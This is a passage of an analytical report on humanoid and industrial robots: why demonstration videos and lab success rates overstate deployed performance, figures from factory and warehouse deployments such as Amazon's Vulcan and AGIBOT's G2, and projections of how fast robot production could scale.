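The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including those with legs and those that balance on two wheels. It excludes workplaces open to the public and robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. The draft covers only the robot itself, and ISO plans a second part on how to install such robots safely for a particular job.

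Novanta, a parts supplier that sits on the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work on the standard began in July 2025 with a three-year timeline. That would mean completion in mid-2028, although Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards* estimates 2027. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project to adopt the standard in Europe. Until a standard for walking robots is finished, a factory that wants them among its workers has to make its own case that they are safe.

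## Why demonstrations overstate deployed performance

Robots usually do worse at a customer's site than in the videos and papers that introduce them. Some of the difference comes from how developers film and score their robots, and the rest comes from conditions that were absent from the robots' training.

### What viewers can't see in a video

A developer can film a robot several times and publish the best attempt. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so a clean clip proves only that the robot can do the task. Viewers can't tell how often it succeeds unless the company publishes that figure, as Physical Intelligence did with its 52% average success rate in the Robot Olympics.

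Editing can also hide how slow a robot is. Rivière and Denain found videos of robots tidying bedrooms that were sped up by as much as ten times. The robotics company SkildAI varied the playback speed in its video of a robot putting AirPods into their charging case, so Rivière and Denain could estimate only that the robot was at least three times slower than a person. Figure's hour-long video of a humanoid sorting parcels had no cuts, which was unusual enough for them to mention.

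Remote control is harder to spot. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids danced, served guests and talked with them. Journalists later found that people had controlled much of this remotely, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *テスラが人型ロボットOptimusの遠隔操作によるデモを自律動作であるかのように披露した*, a Japanese page that cites Business Insider. Other companies disclose remote control, including 1X, which sells a $20,000 home humanoid called Neo and has said that operators in virtual-reality headsets may take over for some tasks. DonanımHaber's *MIT'ten çarpıcı rapor*, a Turkish news account of an MIT report, describes such help as common across the industry.

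Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) covered ten videos from robot makers in October 2026, looking for labels that said the robot was working autonomously. Three videos, all from Figure, had such a label, a fourth had a partial one, five had none, and the site didn't check the last. An unlabeled video may still show a robot working autonomously, and the labels are only the makers' own claims. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), one robot competition in August 2026 gave autonomous performances double weight.

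### People who reset the scene

In demonstrations, somebody usually puts the objects back between attempts. In *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?* (2026), for example, the researchers returned the robot to the same starting pose before every attempt and kept the lighting and calibration fixed within each block of trials. This allows a fair comparison between two policies, but a factory robot has to start each cycle from wherever the last one ended, which may include a dropped part or a half-open box.

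Resetting also takes labour, which a success rate doesn't measure. In the 40-second example, ten seconds of resetting per part by a $30-an-hour worker would cost 8.3 cents, nine times what the robot saves on each part.

### What counts as a success

Two laboratories can score the same attempt differently. DexTrack, a method for controlling robot hands, has two sets of thresholds for success, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that switching between them can change the success rate on the same attempts by nearly 20 percentage points. Another benchmark counts a pick as successful once the robot lifts a cube 20 centimetres, but a factory would also need the robot to put the cube in the right place.

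The scoring in *F4R* (2026) is stricter. The person who judges the recordings doesn't know which method controlled the robot, the object has to stay in place after the robot lets go, and an unclear result counts as a failure.

Even a strict check of the final result can miss mistakes made along the way. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that dropped a bowl, picked it up again and placed it on a plate, which counted as a success. If a factory robot dropped a glass bottle the same way, the product would be lost.

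Which policy looks best can depend on the measure. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four policies on one arm moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins, and three of them each came first on a different measure. NVIDIA's GR00T moved the largest share of items within 30 seconds. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had the best average time relative to a person steering the same arm, though its lead over GR00T was within the margin of error. An older policy called ACT was the most likely to beat the person's time on a single item.

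None of the four policies came close to the person. The two best averaged about 77 seconds per item, counting each outright failure as 240 seconds, while the person averaged 10.5. Someone using their own hands would have been faster still. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes an experiment in which people grasped an object in 3.8 seconds by hand and in 19.7 seconds through a teleoperated humanoid. Arkhangelskiy, whose company Positronic Robotics runs the benchmark, had a computer choose the policy at random and hid from the operator which one was running. Arkhangelskiy trained all the policies with default settings, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap between them and the person.

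### Short runs and familiar objects

Many published success rates are based on very few trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* covers 113 papers on robot hands, 89 of which include tests on a real robot. Of those, 19 don't report the number of trials. Among those that give a number for each task or condition, the most common is ten. Arkhangelskiy checked 13 papers on robot policies and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical and that none of the papers included confidence intervals. Such short tests also end before grippers wear down or lenses collect dust.

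Outside testing helps only if the testers complete their evaluations. On RoboArena, a leaderboard for robot policies, volunteers compare two policies at a time. According to itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that signed up to judge often left their assigned comparisons incomplete. If they dropped the comparisons that were going badly for their own policy, the ranking would be wrong.

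Robots are often tested on objects they trained on, as with all four objects in Arkhangelskiy's test. Only 40 of the 113 papers on robot hands reported tests on unseen objects, and half of those used ten or fewer. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robot might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. In his experience, each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data.

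### Changes in light, dirt and position

Higham and colleagues measured how much such changes matter by altering one condition at a time in simulation. The table shows their results for π0.5.

| Change | Success, moving a bowl | Success, longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 94.6% |
| Lighting | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Background | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Layout of objects | 97.9% | 91.7% |
| Sensor noise | 93.2% | 76.4% |
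| Robot's starting position | 84.9% | 80.8% |
| Camera viewpoint | 69.7% | 49.2% |

Changing the lighting made little difference, but moving the camera roughly halved the success rate on longer tasks. Sensor noise, the closest condition tested to a dirty lens, did much more harm on long tasks than on short ones.

Changed conditions also slow the robot down. With the camera moved, successful attempts at the bowl tasks typically took about 22% longer. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the robot would complete about 40% fewer tasks an hour.

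Simulated results don't always match real ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and 47 of 50 on a real arm. Performance can also vary with the setup on real hardware. Arkhangelskiy found that GR00T's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and the bin were on the same or opposite sides. A maintenance worker who remounts a camera could cause a similar change in performance without noticing.

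### Packing bags at a Siemens factory

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt et al., 2026) describes how a Siemens team fine-tuned π0.5, a robot foundation model, for one packing job at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a connector cable from a pile of similar bags, then tuck it into the space left in a cardboard box that already held the product. Nothing could stick up above the product, because the box had to close flat.

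The team made the conditions as favourable as it could by installing extra lights, fixing the box and the bin in place, and fitting the two arms with 3D-printed fingertips suited to plastic bags.

The team also changed the packing method. A person would shake the bag so that the contents sank to the bottom, then curl it into the gap. In a laboratory copy of the station, where the team recorded about 900 practice attempts, operators found both motions hard to teleoperate consistently. Repeated shaking was also hard to learn because the policy has no memory. The team therefore had one arm grip an empty part of the bag, lift the bag so that the contents sank under their own weight, and put it in the box. The other arm pushed in whatever stuck out and pressed the bag flat.

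The team then had about two weeks in the factory. It recorded 2,535 demonstrations averaging 14 seconds each, or about ten hours of data. It started with an easy version of the job and removed the constraints one at a time.

| Stage | Episodes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 693 | Few bags, all easy to grip, with their contents settled on one side |
| Round 2 | 199 | As before, but the robot had to move some bags before gripping them |
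| Round 3 | 1,401 | Dense piles of scrambled bags, as in production |
| Between rounds | 242 | Recoveries from failed grips, double picks and poor placements |

After each round, the team fine-tuned π0.5 on everything it had recorded so far. The policy had to succeed in at least 70% of test attempts before the next round could begin.

In the final test, the robot worked through a bin of 30 bags three times. The contents were settled on one side in the first trial, and the other two trials matched production conditions. The robot had one minute per bag, and a person removed the bag after each attempt, whether or not the attempt had succeeded.

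Zhu and colleagues sorted the failures from the two production-like trials into four types, and some attempts failed in more than one way. In 65% of failed attempts, some of the contents stayed on top of the product. The robot picked up several bags at once in 23%, didn't push the bag fully into the box in 15%, and missed the bag or gripped it badly in 15%.

The team wrote that the success rates "did not meet expectations" but didn't publish them, so any figure is an inference. The percentages fit 13 failures in each 30-bag trial, which would mean the robot packed about 57% of the bags correctly. They would also fit 26 failures per trial, or 13% success, but 57% seems more likely because earlier versions had exceeded 70% under easier conditions. Even at 57%, the robot would fail about 47 times as often as the 40-second example allows.

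The robot had trained at the same station on the same kind of bag, so editing and unfamiliar surroundings can't explain this result. Zhu and colleagues traced a large share of the failures to cameras with a poor view of the bag or the box. They suggest using the second arm's camera for another angle, giving the policy a memory, and letting an operator take over when the policy gets stuck. Operators had deliberately caused failures during training so they could record recoveries, but those failures may not have matched the ones the policy produced by itself.

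If the team had stopped after round 1, it could truthfully have reported at least 70% success on a real factory floor. The test would have differed from the production job only in how neat the pile was.

### A readiness score for 324 models

Kube and colleagues looked for the same gap across the research literature. They drew up 149 criteria for industrial use, such as safety, response time and integration with other equipment, and applied them to papers on 324 models gathered by October 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored each of the 48,276 pairs of paper and criterion separately. It had to answer no unless the paper clearly showed that the model or the system around it met the criterion.

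Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 met the most criteria, 18 of 149 (12%). About three quarters of the models met at least one criterion for adaptability, but only 3.4% met any for safety, 4.9% for real-time performance, and 7.1% for cost and integration.

These scores depend on what researchers chose to write down, so they are a poor guide to how well a robot works. Researchers writing about a new training method have little reason to describe an emergency stop, and a company may have built one without publishing anything about it. By this count, π0 met 3 criteria and the older OpenVLA met 11, yet Siemens chose π0's successor for its factory.

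The check on GPT-5.1 was also limited to three papers, on which an expert agreed with 96.6% of its answers. But the expert judged that only 31 of the 447 criteria were met, so answering no every time would have produced 93% agreement. GPT-5.1 missed 7 of the 31. If it missed the same share elsewhere, the best model's score would rise from 12% to about 16%. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers rarely document safety and integration than that no model could work in a factory.

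### Epoch AI's ratings of industrial tasks

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated tasks, rather than models, on a five-stage scale from early research to production deployment. They based each rating on the best robot of any shape.

| Task | Rating, February 2026 | Best evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions planks | A person does all the screwing |
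| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Robots plug cables into ports that are easy to reach | Nobody had tried the whole job in a cramped case |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Robots handle keys, earphones and shoelaces | No demonstrated success with new objects |
| Sort parcels on a conveyor | Validated in lab | Figure's humanoid was about 95% accurate for an hour | About four times slower than a worker |
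| Pick items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch work in warehouses | Each robot does a narrow job |

A robot's success rate can fall sharply on a harder version of the same task. Google DeepMind's robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of shoelace tying after training on 2,000 demonstrations. It succeeded 40% of the time on a messier version, even after training on 3,000.

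Figure's parcel demonstration was long and fairly reliable, but the robots were still far from saving money. Even at the $10.42 an hour that Holson budgets per robot, the four robots needed to do the work of one $30-an-hour worker would cost nearly $42 an hour. Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure's humanoid at $130,000, more than twice the robot price in Holson's budget.

Vulcan works at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't handle an item, but it operates in an area without people, and its arm has a very limited range of movement. Rivière and Denain estimate that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists, not published counts.

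A factory may be able to use a robot for a related job even when the rating is low. The rating for cables refers to a whole desktop computer, but CATL was already using humanoids to insert connectors into battery packs. The rating for small objects requires success with new keys or cards, but a factory may need to insert the same part all year.

The parcel rating is the most likely to be out of date, because Rivière and Denain already considered the robot good enough for limited use, although they knew of no real deployment at the time. Physical Intelligence showed transfer with π0.7 in April 2026, but the task was folding shirts, so the result doesn't change the rating for precise insertion.

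### Questions to ask about a success rate

Before carrying a success rate over to its own costs, a factory needs answers to these questions:

1. **How many attempts did the team make, and did it publish all of them?** The count should include attempts that the team stopped early or left out because of a technical fault.
2. **Who controlled the robot?** The answer should cover operators who took over for a few seconds as well as those who steered throughout.
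3. **What did people do between attempts?** The factory should add their time to the cost of each part, or pay for a machine that does the same work.
4. **Would the factory accept everything that counted as a success?** A scratched part may pass a laboratory's test and fail the customer's.
5. **How long did each finished unit take at real speed?** Time spent on failures and recoveries belongs in the total.
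6. **What was new to the robot?** A plant that makes one product under fixed lights can accept familiar parts, but a warehouse that receives new goods every week can't.
7. **How long did the robot run, and what changed during that time?** The test should cover every shift that the robot will work.

If the developer can't answer, the factory can run the robot at its own station with its own parts and record every time someone touches the robot or the work.

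## What robots at work have achieved

Few companies have answered all seven questions about the robots they put to work. Amazon has come closer than most, with an analysis of 100,000 attempts by robots to stock shelves in one of its warehouses. Robot makers usually announce a large total and disclose little about failures or help from people. Dividing that total by the hours worked often shows that the robot is slower than the announcement suggests.

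### Filling shelves at Amazon

Amazon's Vulcan robot puts goods into the fabric compartments of tall mobile shelves, a job called stowing. The compartments are often nearly full, and elastic bands across the front stop items from falling out. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 100,000 attempts, each checked by a person.

The robot stowed the item correctly in 85.9% of attempts. In 9.3%, it couldn't fit the item in but kept hold of it, so the system could try again later. The other 4.8% were defects. In most of these, the item fell to the floor, but 244 attempts, or one in 410 overall, damaged something.

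This is well short of the 99% or more that roboticists reported to Rivière and Denain for warehouse robots. Amazon's robots may have improved in the meantime, or the roboticists may count only failures that stop the robot.

In March 2025 the robots each stowed an average of 224 items an hour, and workers on the same floor averaged 243. One person checks incoming items and feeds three robots, so the robots stow 672 items per hour of that person's time, almost three times what a worker stows by hand. At these rates, three robots also cause about 38 defects an hour. If each defect took a minute to fix, a second person would spend 38 minutes of every hour fixing them. Output would then fall to about 410 items per hour of labour, which is still about 70% more than a worker stows by hand, before counting the cost of the machines.

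Vulcan combines learned and engineered control. Trained networks estimate the free space in each compartment, and in some tests a trained model predicted which attempts would succeed. Engineers designed the robot's set of motions, such as sweeping items aside with a thin metal plank, and force sensors guide them. Separate machines turn the items and pull back the elastic bands. Amazon chose several specialised machines over one general robot because they can work in parallel and are more reliable.

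### Testing tablets at Longcheer

AGIBOT, a Chinese humanoid maker, has put its G2 robots to work in a tablet factory in Nanchang. The factory belongs to Longcheer, which makes devices for Xiaomi, Samsung and Lenovo. The robots take tablets off a conveyor, place them in test machines and sort them by test result.

CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reported that the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error during an eight-hour factory shift in April. By the 3/n rule, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.13%, or about one in 760. But 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper, gave the shift's success rate only as above 99.9%, and The Financial Daily gave it as above 99.5%, which would allow up to 11 failures. The speed is also unclear. The total works out to about 285 tasks an hour, but most reports give 310, which AGIBOT (2026) called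 the maximum in its April announcement.

Other reports attribute the same result to another company. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) credits 2,283 error-free tasks in eight hours to a G2 from PIABOT Robotics, and Gasgoo's *PIA Automation's G2 Robot rolls off mass production line* credits them to PIA Automation's G2. Liao's *China’s Pia Automation, AgiBot Set Up Robotics Venture* (2025) reports that PIA and AGIBOT formed a joint venture in 2025. These reports almost certainly describe one trial, so they should count as one success.

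In June, eight G2 robots worked at the factory for six days while AGIBOT broadcast them live. AGIBOT (2026) reported 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks, 17,625 tablets and a success rate of 99.99%. That success rate implies about six failures, or one in 10,000 tasks, far below the one in 108 allowed in the 40-second example.

At least one failure required human intervention. Zhang (2026), in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, describes a communication fault that left two tablets stacked on top of each other. The robot was working again about two minutes later. An AGIBOT manager quoted in etnet's *【ＡＩ】智元「精靈G2」到龍旗科技工廠直播「上班」，負責平板產線質檢* (2026) blamed the conveyor rather than the robot, saying the conveyor hadn't moved the previous tablet away. But the robot followed its programmed sequence and put the next tablet down anyway, whereas a worker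 would have noticed that the space was occupied.

The manager said this fault occurred on the first afternoon. Gao (2026) had used AGIBOT's data to report a 100% success rate for that day in *智元精灵G2开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖真实作业直播*. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) described the run as continuous and "24/7", but the robots worked during the factory's hours, 8 a.m. to 7 p.m.

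Over the 64 hours, the line finished a tablet every 13 seconds on average. It has to finish one every 11.25 seconds to meet its orders, according to Yicai's *速度不及人工、成本高于机械臂，3C代工厂为何重押人形机器人？* (2026), whose reporter visited the factory. A robot handles two tablets in 18 to 22 seconds, or 9 to 11 seconds each, which is fast enough, so some of the delay probably came from waiting for other equipment. AGIBOT's manager estimated the robots' efficiency at 80–90% of a person's.

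The eight robots replaced eight inspection workers, who moved to other jobs. A worker had run seven test machines and needed nine seconds per tablet, but the robot that Yicai's reporter watched served only four machines. Staff also have to change the robots' batteries at lunchtime, because each battery lasts about four hours.

A G2 costs about as much as two years of a worker's labour. If it covers a day and a night shift at 86% of the required pace, it could pay for itself in about 14 months, not counting the costs of integration, maintenance or supervision. AGIBOT advertised 36 hours to integrate the robots into the line and four months for the whole project, but Yicai reports that the two companies' teams spent nearly ten months reaching the June result. Zhang says the teams fixed about 60 problems during that work, including sensor errors that made robots collide.

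Longcheer already inspects phones with conventional arms, which work faster than the G2. The manager in charge of the robots still considers an arm the best choice for a single step. Longcheer is interested in humanoids because electronics makers now replace some products every six months, and a line built around arms can lose its value when orders fall. The G2 would have an advantage if it could move to other work quickly. AGIBOT says retraining it for a changeover takes no more than four hours, but the head of Longcheer's robotics business told Zhang that algorithm engineers still need to train it for each new application.

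### Loading machines

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the humanoid robot Figure 02 put sheet-metal parts on a fixture for conventional robots to weld. It had two seconds to place each part within 5 millimetres of its target position. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts loaded in over 1,250 hours of operation, and BMW Group gives the same totals.

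These figures work out to 72 parts an hour. Each cycle handled three parts, so the average cycle took 150 seconds, but the line required 84-second cycles. The robot may have spent the rest of the time waiting for the line. BMW describes ten-hour shifts every weekday for ten months, but 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts, or 25 weeks. That fits better with Figure's mention of six months of daily running.

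Figure set targets of more than 99% success per shift and no interventions, but published no results for either. It said the forearm failed more often than any other part, and it redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. The company has since retired Figure 02.

Its successor, Figure 03, started a different job at Spartanburg in June 2026. BMWBlog's *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (2026) says it takes unsorted parts from large containers and arranges them on a trolley in the order workers will need them. The robot therefore has to recognise parts as well as place them. TimesLIVE's *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants* (2026) quotes Figure's chief executive calling the earlier trial proof that humanoids are useful. Neither report gives a speed or success rate for the new job.

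The totals from ZhaoFeng, the bearing maker mentioned earlier, are harder to explain. Its Kuavo humanoids, made by Leju Robotics, take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. City News Service reports that 15 robots loaded more than 60,000 parts in a year, with around 1,000 hours of operation. If the 1,000 hours are the total for all the robots, each worked for only about 67 hours. If each robot worked 1,000 hours, it loaded only about four parts an hour. At 15 seconds a part, a skilled worker could have loaded 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or about six weeks.

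The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, and they now handle more than ten types of part. A fixed arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, but ZhaoFeng would have to adapt it each time the line changed. The Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds, which is near the break-even speed in the worked example only if the robot has work for most of the shift. These totals give no indication that it does.

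In one loading job, the robot was faster than the worker. A G2 puts aluminium seat-belt parts on a machine that cuts screw threads into them. Xinhua reports that this took a worker about 18 seconds and the robot as little as 12.9, a speed at which it could load about 40% more parts an hour. China Daily's *Ningbo robots ready to join production line* (2025) gives 12 seconds and places the demonstration in PIA's own factory. Both robot times are best times, though, and neither report gives the robot's failure rate.

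Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, is testing robots at three garment makers, where they separate pieces of cut fabric and position them for sewing machines. Xinhua reports that, for one product category and one type of fabric, the robots separated 97% of pieces successfully and more than 98% of the resulting sewing met the quality standard. If the two kinds of failure are independent, about one piece in 20 goes wrong, so someone has to stay nearby. Aitu estimates that a robot pays for itself in 18 months, but has not given the hourly output a factory would need to check this.

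### Carrying boxes and sorting parcels

Agility's Digit has worked in a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO since 2023, at first as a trial and since June 2024 under a commercial contract. It lifts totes onto a conveyor. In October 2026, Agility Robotics (2026) reported that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there under the contract. Over about 610 weekdays, that averages roughly 165 a day, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour shift, across however many robots GXO uses. A single robot working the same shifts and moving one tote a minute would have reached 100,000 in about ten months.

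Báo Mới's *GXO mở rộng robot hình người Digit tới hai kho tại Mỹ* (2026) notes that the companies gave no operating cost, payback time or labour savings. The total of 65,000 operating hours they gave covers all of Digit's customers, so it can't be used to calculate GXO's totes per hour. The success rate is about 98%, according to *Андроиды выходят на смену*, an overview by the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti.

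At a Schaeffler car-parts factory in South Carolina, the humanoid robot Digit carries 11-kilogram baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says the walk takes about a minute and the robot works two four-hour shifts with a break to recharge. It works behind a plexiglass barrier because it can't yet detect people nearby.

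Agility told the newspaper that a robot costs $10 to $25 an hour, compared with a starting wage of $20 at the plant. The lower end of that range is too low for Digit v5, whose rental price comes to more than $12 an hour even if the robot runs nonstop, and roughly $50 an hour if it works a single shift.

Boston Dynamics' Stretch seems to unload containers faster than a person at the clothing company Gap's warehouses. Rivière and Denain estimate its price at $300,000 to $500,000, so a warehouse needs enough containers to keep it busy. AGIBOT's new heavy-duty humanoid, the G2 Max, works more slowly. According to ITHome's *智元发布重载具身机器人精灵 G2 Max，双臂额定负载 40kg* (2026), it takes 80 boxes an hour off a stack in warehouses, with more than 99% success.

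Parcel sorting has improved the most since Rivière and Denain rated it in February 2026, when Figure's humanoid was about four times slower than a worker. In May, Figure held a ten-hour contest between its robot and a person. Both had to place parcels on a moving belt with the barcode facing down. According to Vedomosti, the robot handled 12,732 parcels and the person 12,924, a difference of 1.5%. The person took breaks, so they were faster than the robot while working.

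The robot made more mistakes. Vedomosti's reporter watched the broadcast for five minutes and saw it place two boxes incorrectly. It would have handled about 106 parcels in that time, so the error rate was around 2%, though a five-minute sample is too short to give a precise rate. This is one of the few failure counts here that didn't come from a robot's maker or user. The contest was a demonstration, not work on a customer's production line.

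### The deployments compared

The table compares these cases. A dash marks a missing figure, and the hourly rates for BMW, ZhaoFeng and GXO are averages calculated from the totals.

| Robot and job | Run and output | Speed | Success rate | Human help | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan, stowing at Amazon | 100,000 attempts | 224 items an hour; workers 243 | 85.9%, with 4.8% defects | One person feeds three robots | Amazon (Hudson and colleagues) |
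| G2, tablets at Longcheer, April | 8 hours, 2,283 tasks | 285 tasks an hour | From "above 99.5%" to no errors | — | AGIBOT and press |
| G2, tablets at Longcheer, June | 64 hours, 17,625 tablets | 275 an hour; line needs 320 | 99.99% | One known intervention; battery changes | AGIBOT; Yicai visited |
| Figure 02, metal parts at BMW | 1,250 hours, 90,000 parts | 72 an hour; line's limit 129 | — (target 99%) | — (target zero) | Figure and BMW |
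| Kuavo, bearing parts at ZhaoFeng | 1,000 hours, 60,000 parts | 60 an hour; a worker could do 240 | Over 98% | — | City News Service |
| G2, seat-belt parts at PIA | — | 12–12.9 seconds; worker 18 | — | — | PIA and press |
| Aitu, cut fabric | Trials at three firms | — | 97% separated; over 98% of sewing passed | Workers run the rest of the line | Aitu |
| Digit, totes at GXO | 28 months, 100,000 totes | About 20 an hour for all robots | About 98% | — | Agility; Vedomosti |
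| Digit, baskets at Schaeffler | 8 hours a day | About a minute per walk | — | — | Agility, via The Wall Street Journal |
| Stretch, boxes at Gap | — | Appears faster than a person | Over 99%, from interviews | A worker brings it to the container | Rivière and Denain |
| Figure, parcel contest | 10 hours, 12,732 parcels | 1,273 an hour; person 1,292 | About 98% in a five-minute sample | — | Figure; Vedomosti |

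AGIBOT has proposed a way to compare such cases. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes the measure, which the company calls Worken:

effective hours = robots × autonomous hours per robot × (output ÷ benchmark output)

Measured against a worker's pace, Amazon's robots had done about 2,060 effective hours of work by the time they reached 500,000 stows, or about one worker's year. Kuavo did 250 effective hours in its year at ZhaoFeng. Measured against the pace the line required, Figure 02 did 700 effective hours over its whole deployment. The robots at Longcheer did 440 in six days, a high total for such a short run, because all eight were in steady use. The measure leaves out the robots' cost and the time people spend helping them, so it can't show whether a robot saves money.

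Nearly all of these robots repeat one short job on one family of products, at a station that people have prepared. Amazon's robot handles a wider range of products, since a single warehouse can hold more than a million different items. But its body is the least general in the table apart from Stretch's, and its station has special machinery for each part of the job. The humanoids' bodies could do many jobs, but each robot does only one, with a few kinds of object.

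These robots' control is also less general than one might expect from their bodies. Agility's engineers map each workplace and set up Digit's job as a sequence of steps with fixed pick-up and drop-off points. The robot controls its own balance and walking. Gasgoo says the G2 runs a foundation model called GO-1, but the stacked tablets show that at least part of its work at Longcheer followed a fixed sequence. Kuavo's grasping depends more on training, and its makers had to add factory data with oil stains and changing light to get above 98%. These deployments are evidence that learned perception and gripping can work in a factory, but not that a robot can take over a new job from an instruction.

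Robots do worse where the workstation or the task is less fixed. Vedomosti cites a Reuters report from August 2026 in which staff at a robot training centre in Liuzhou, China, said their machines sorted boxes and packed products at about 20% of human speed. Reuters also described a robot that had learned a task at one station but failed at the next, where the equipment, part positions and lighting were slightly different. At the Siemens plant in Erlangen, a humanoid from the British company Humanoid moved 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours with an accuracy above 90%, which means it made up to about one mistake every ten minutes.

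### Planned deployments and trials that went quiet

Several customers have decided to expand anyway. Humanoid plans to deploy an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler's factories by 2032, according to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*. The first phase runs from December 2026 to June 2027 at two German sites. Robots will handle boxes at one site and undergo tests close to full scale at the other. Schaeffler also plans to use hundreds of Digits by 2030.

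Longcheer has signed a framework order for nearly 1,000 G2 robots. GXO will start using Digit at two more American warehouses in early 2027, and has signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from the American company Apptronik over four years. Framework orders and letters of intent usually let the customer buy fewer robots than planned, so these totals are weaker evidence than repeat purchases would be. Apollo 2 has achieved a 96% success rate in Mercedes-Benz factories, or one failure in 25 attempts. BMW is testing a wheeled humanoid called AEON in battery assembly at its Leipzig plant.

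Public updates on other trials have stopped. GXO, for example, tested a robot from the American startup Reflex in 2024, and Vedomosti reports no news since then on whether the programme continued. Companies have little reason to publish the failure rate of a robot they decide not to keep, so the deployments with public figures probably performed better than the average trial.

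## How fast robots could be built

The largest plans announced so far involve one or two thousand humanoids at a single customer over several years. If robots could do most manual work for less than a worker costs, companies would want millions. Robot factories and their parts suppliers would have to grow enormously.

### Production today

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

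| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière give that trend little weight because growing from hundreds of robots to thousands is much easier than growing from hundreds of thousands to millions, and because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The starting figure is also uncertain, since Reuters counted only about 7,000 sales in 2025.

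Humanoid robot shipments have kept growing fast in 2026, but factories still buy few of the robots. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots together, while more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the recording of training data. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places, whose demand is a poor predictor of how many robots factories will want.

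Manufacturers already make about 36 times as many robot arms as humanoids. Since a humanoid is rarely the best form for industrial work, factories could widely adopt arms with better control policies well before humanoid production catches up.

### How fast output grew in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière looked for cases in which demand for a complex product suddenly jumped. Most of the cases they found were in wartime. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after the jump, and the last column divides the later factor by the earlier one.

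| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | about 4.7 |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

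They use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 for robots, which leaves out the highest and lowest cases. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, and building the industry took four years even with massive government funding. The drone figure looks low for a war in which small workshops expanded to make more than 2 million camera-guided drones a year. It is close to the growth rate for drones of all kinds, so production of military drones probably grew much faster.

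Suppose demand for humanoids surges at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière assume that output will by then have reached 200,000 a year and be doubling every nine months, which is growth of 2.52 times a year. Three years later:

output = 200,000 × (2.52 × speed-up)³

A speed-up of 1.4 gives about 9 million humanoids a year and a speed-up of 2.2 gives about 34 million, rounded to a range of 10–30 million. The starting point still looks reasonable. The annualized rate in the third quarter of 2026 was 64,000 humanoids, and doubling every nine months would bring that to about 230,000 by the end of 2027.

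Robot companies can't order car makers to build robots the way wartime governments could order them to build tanks. But a machine that replaces a large share of manual labour might attract more money than any of these products did.

### Factories and parts

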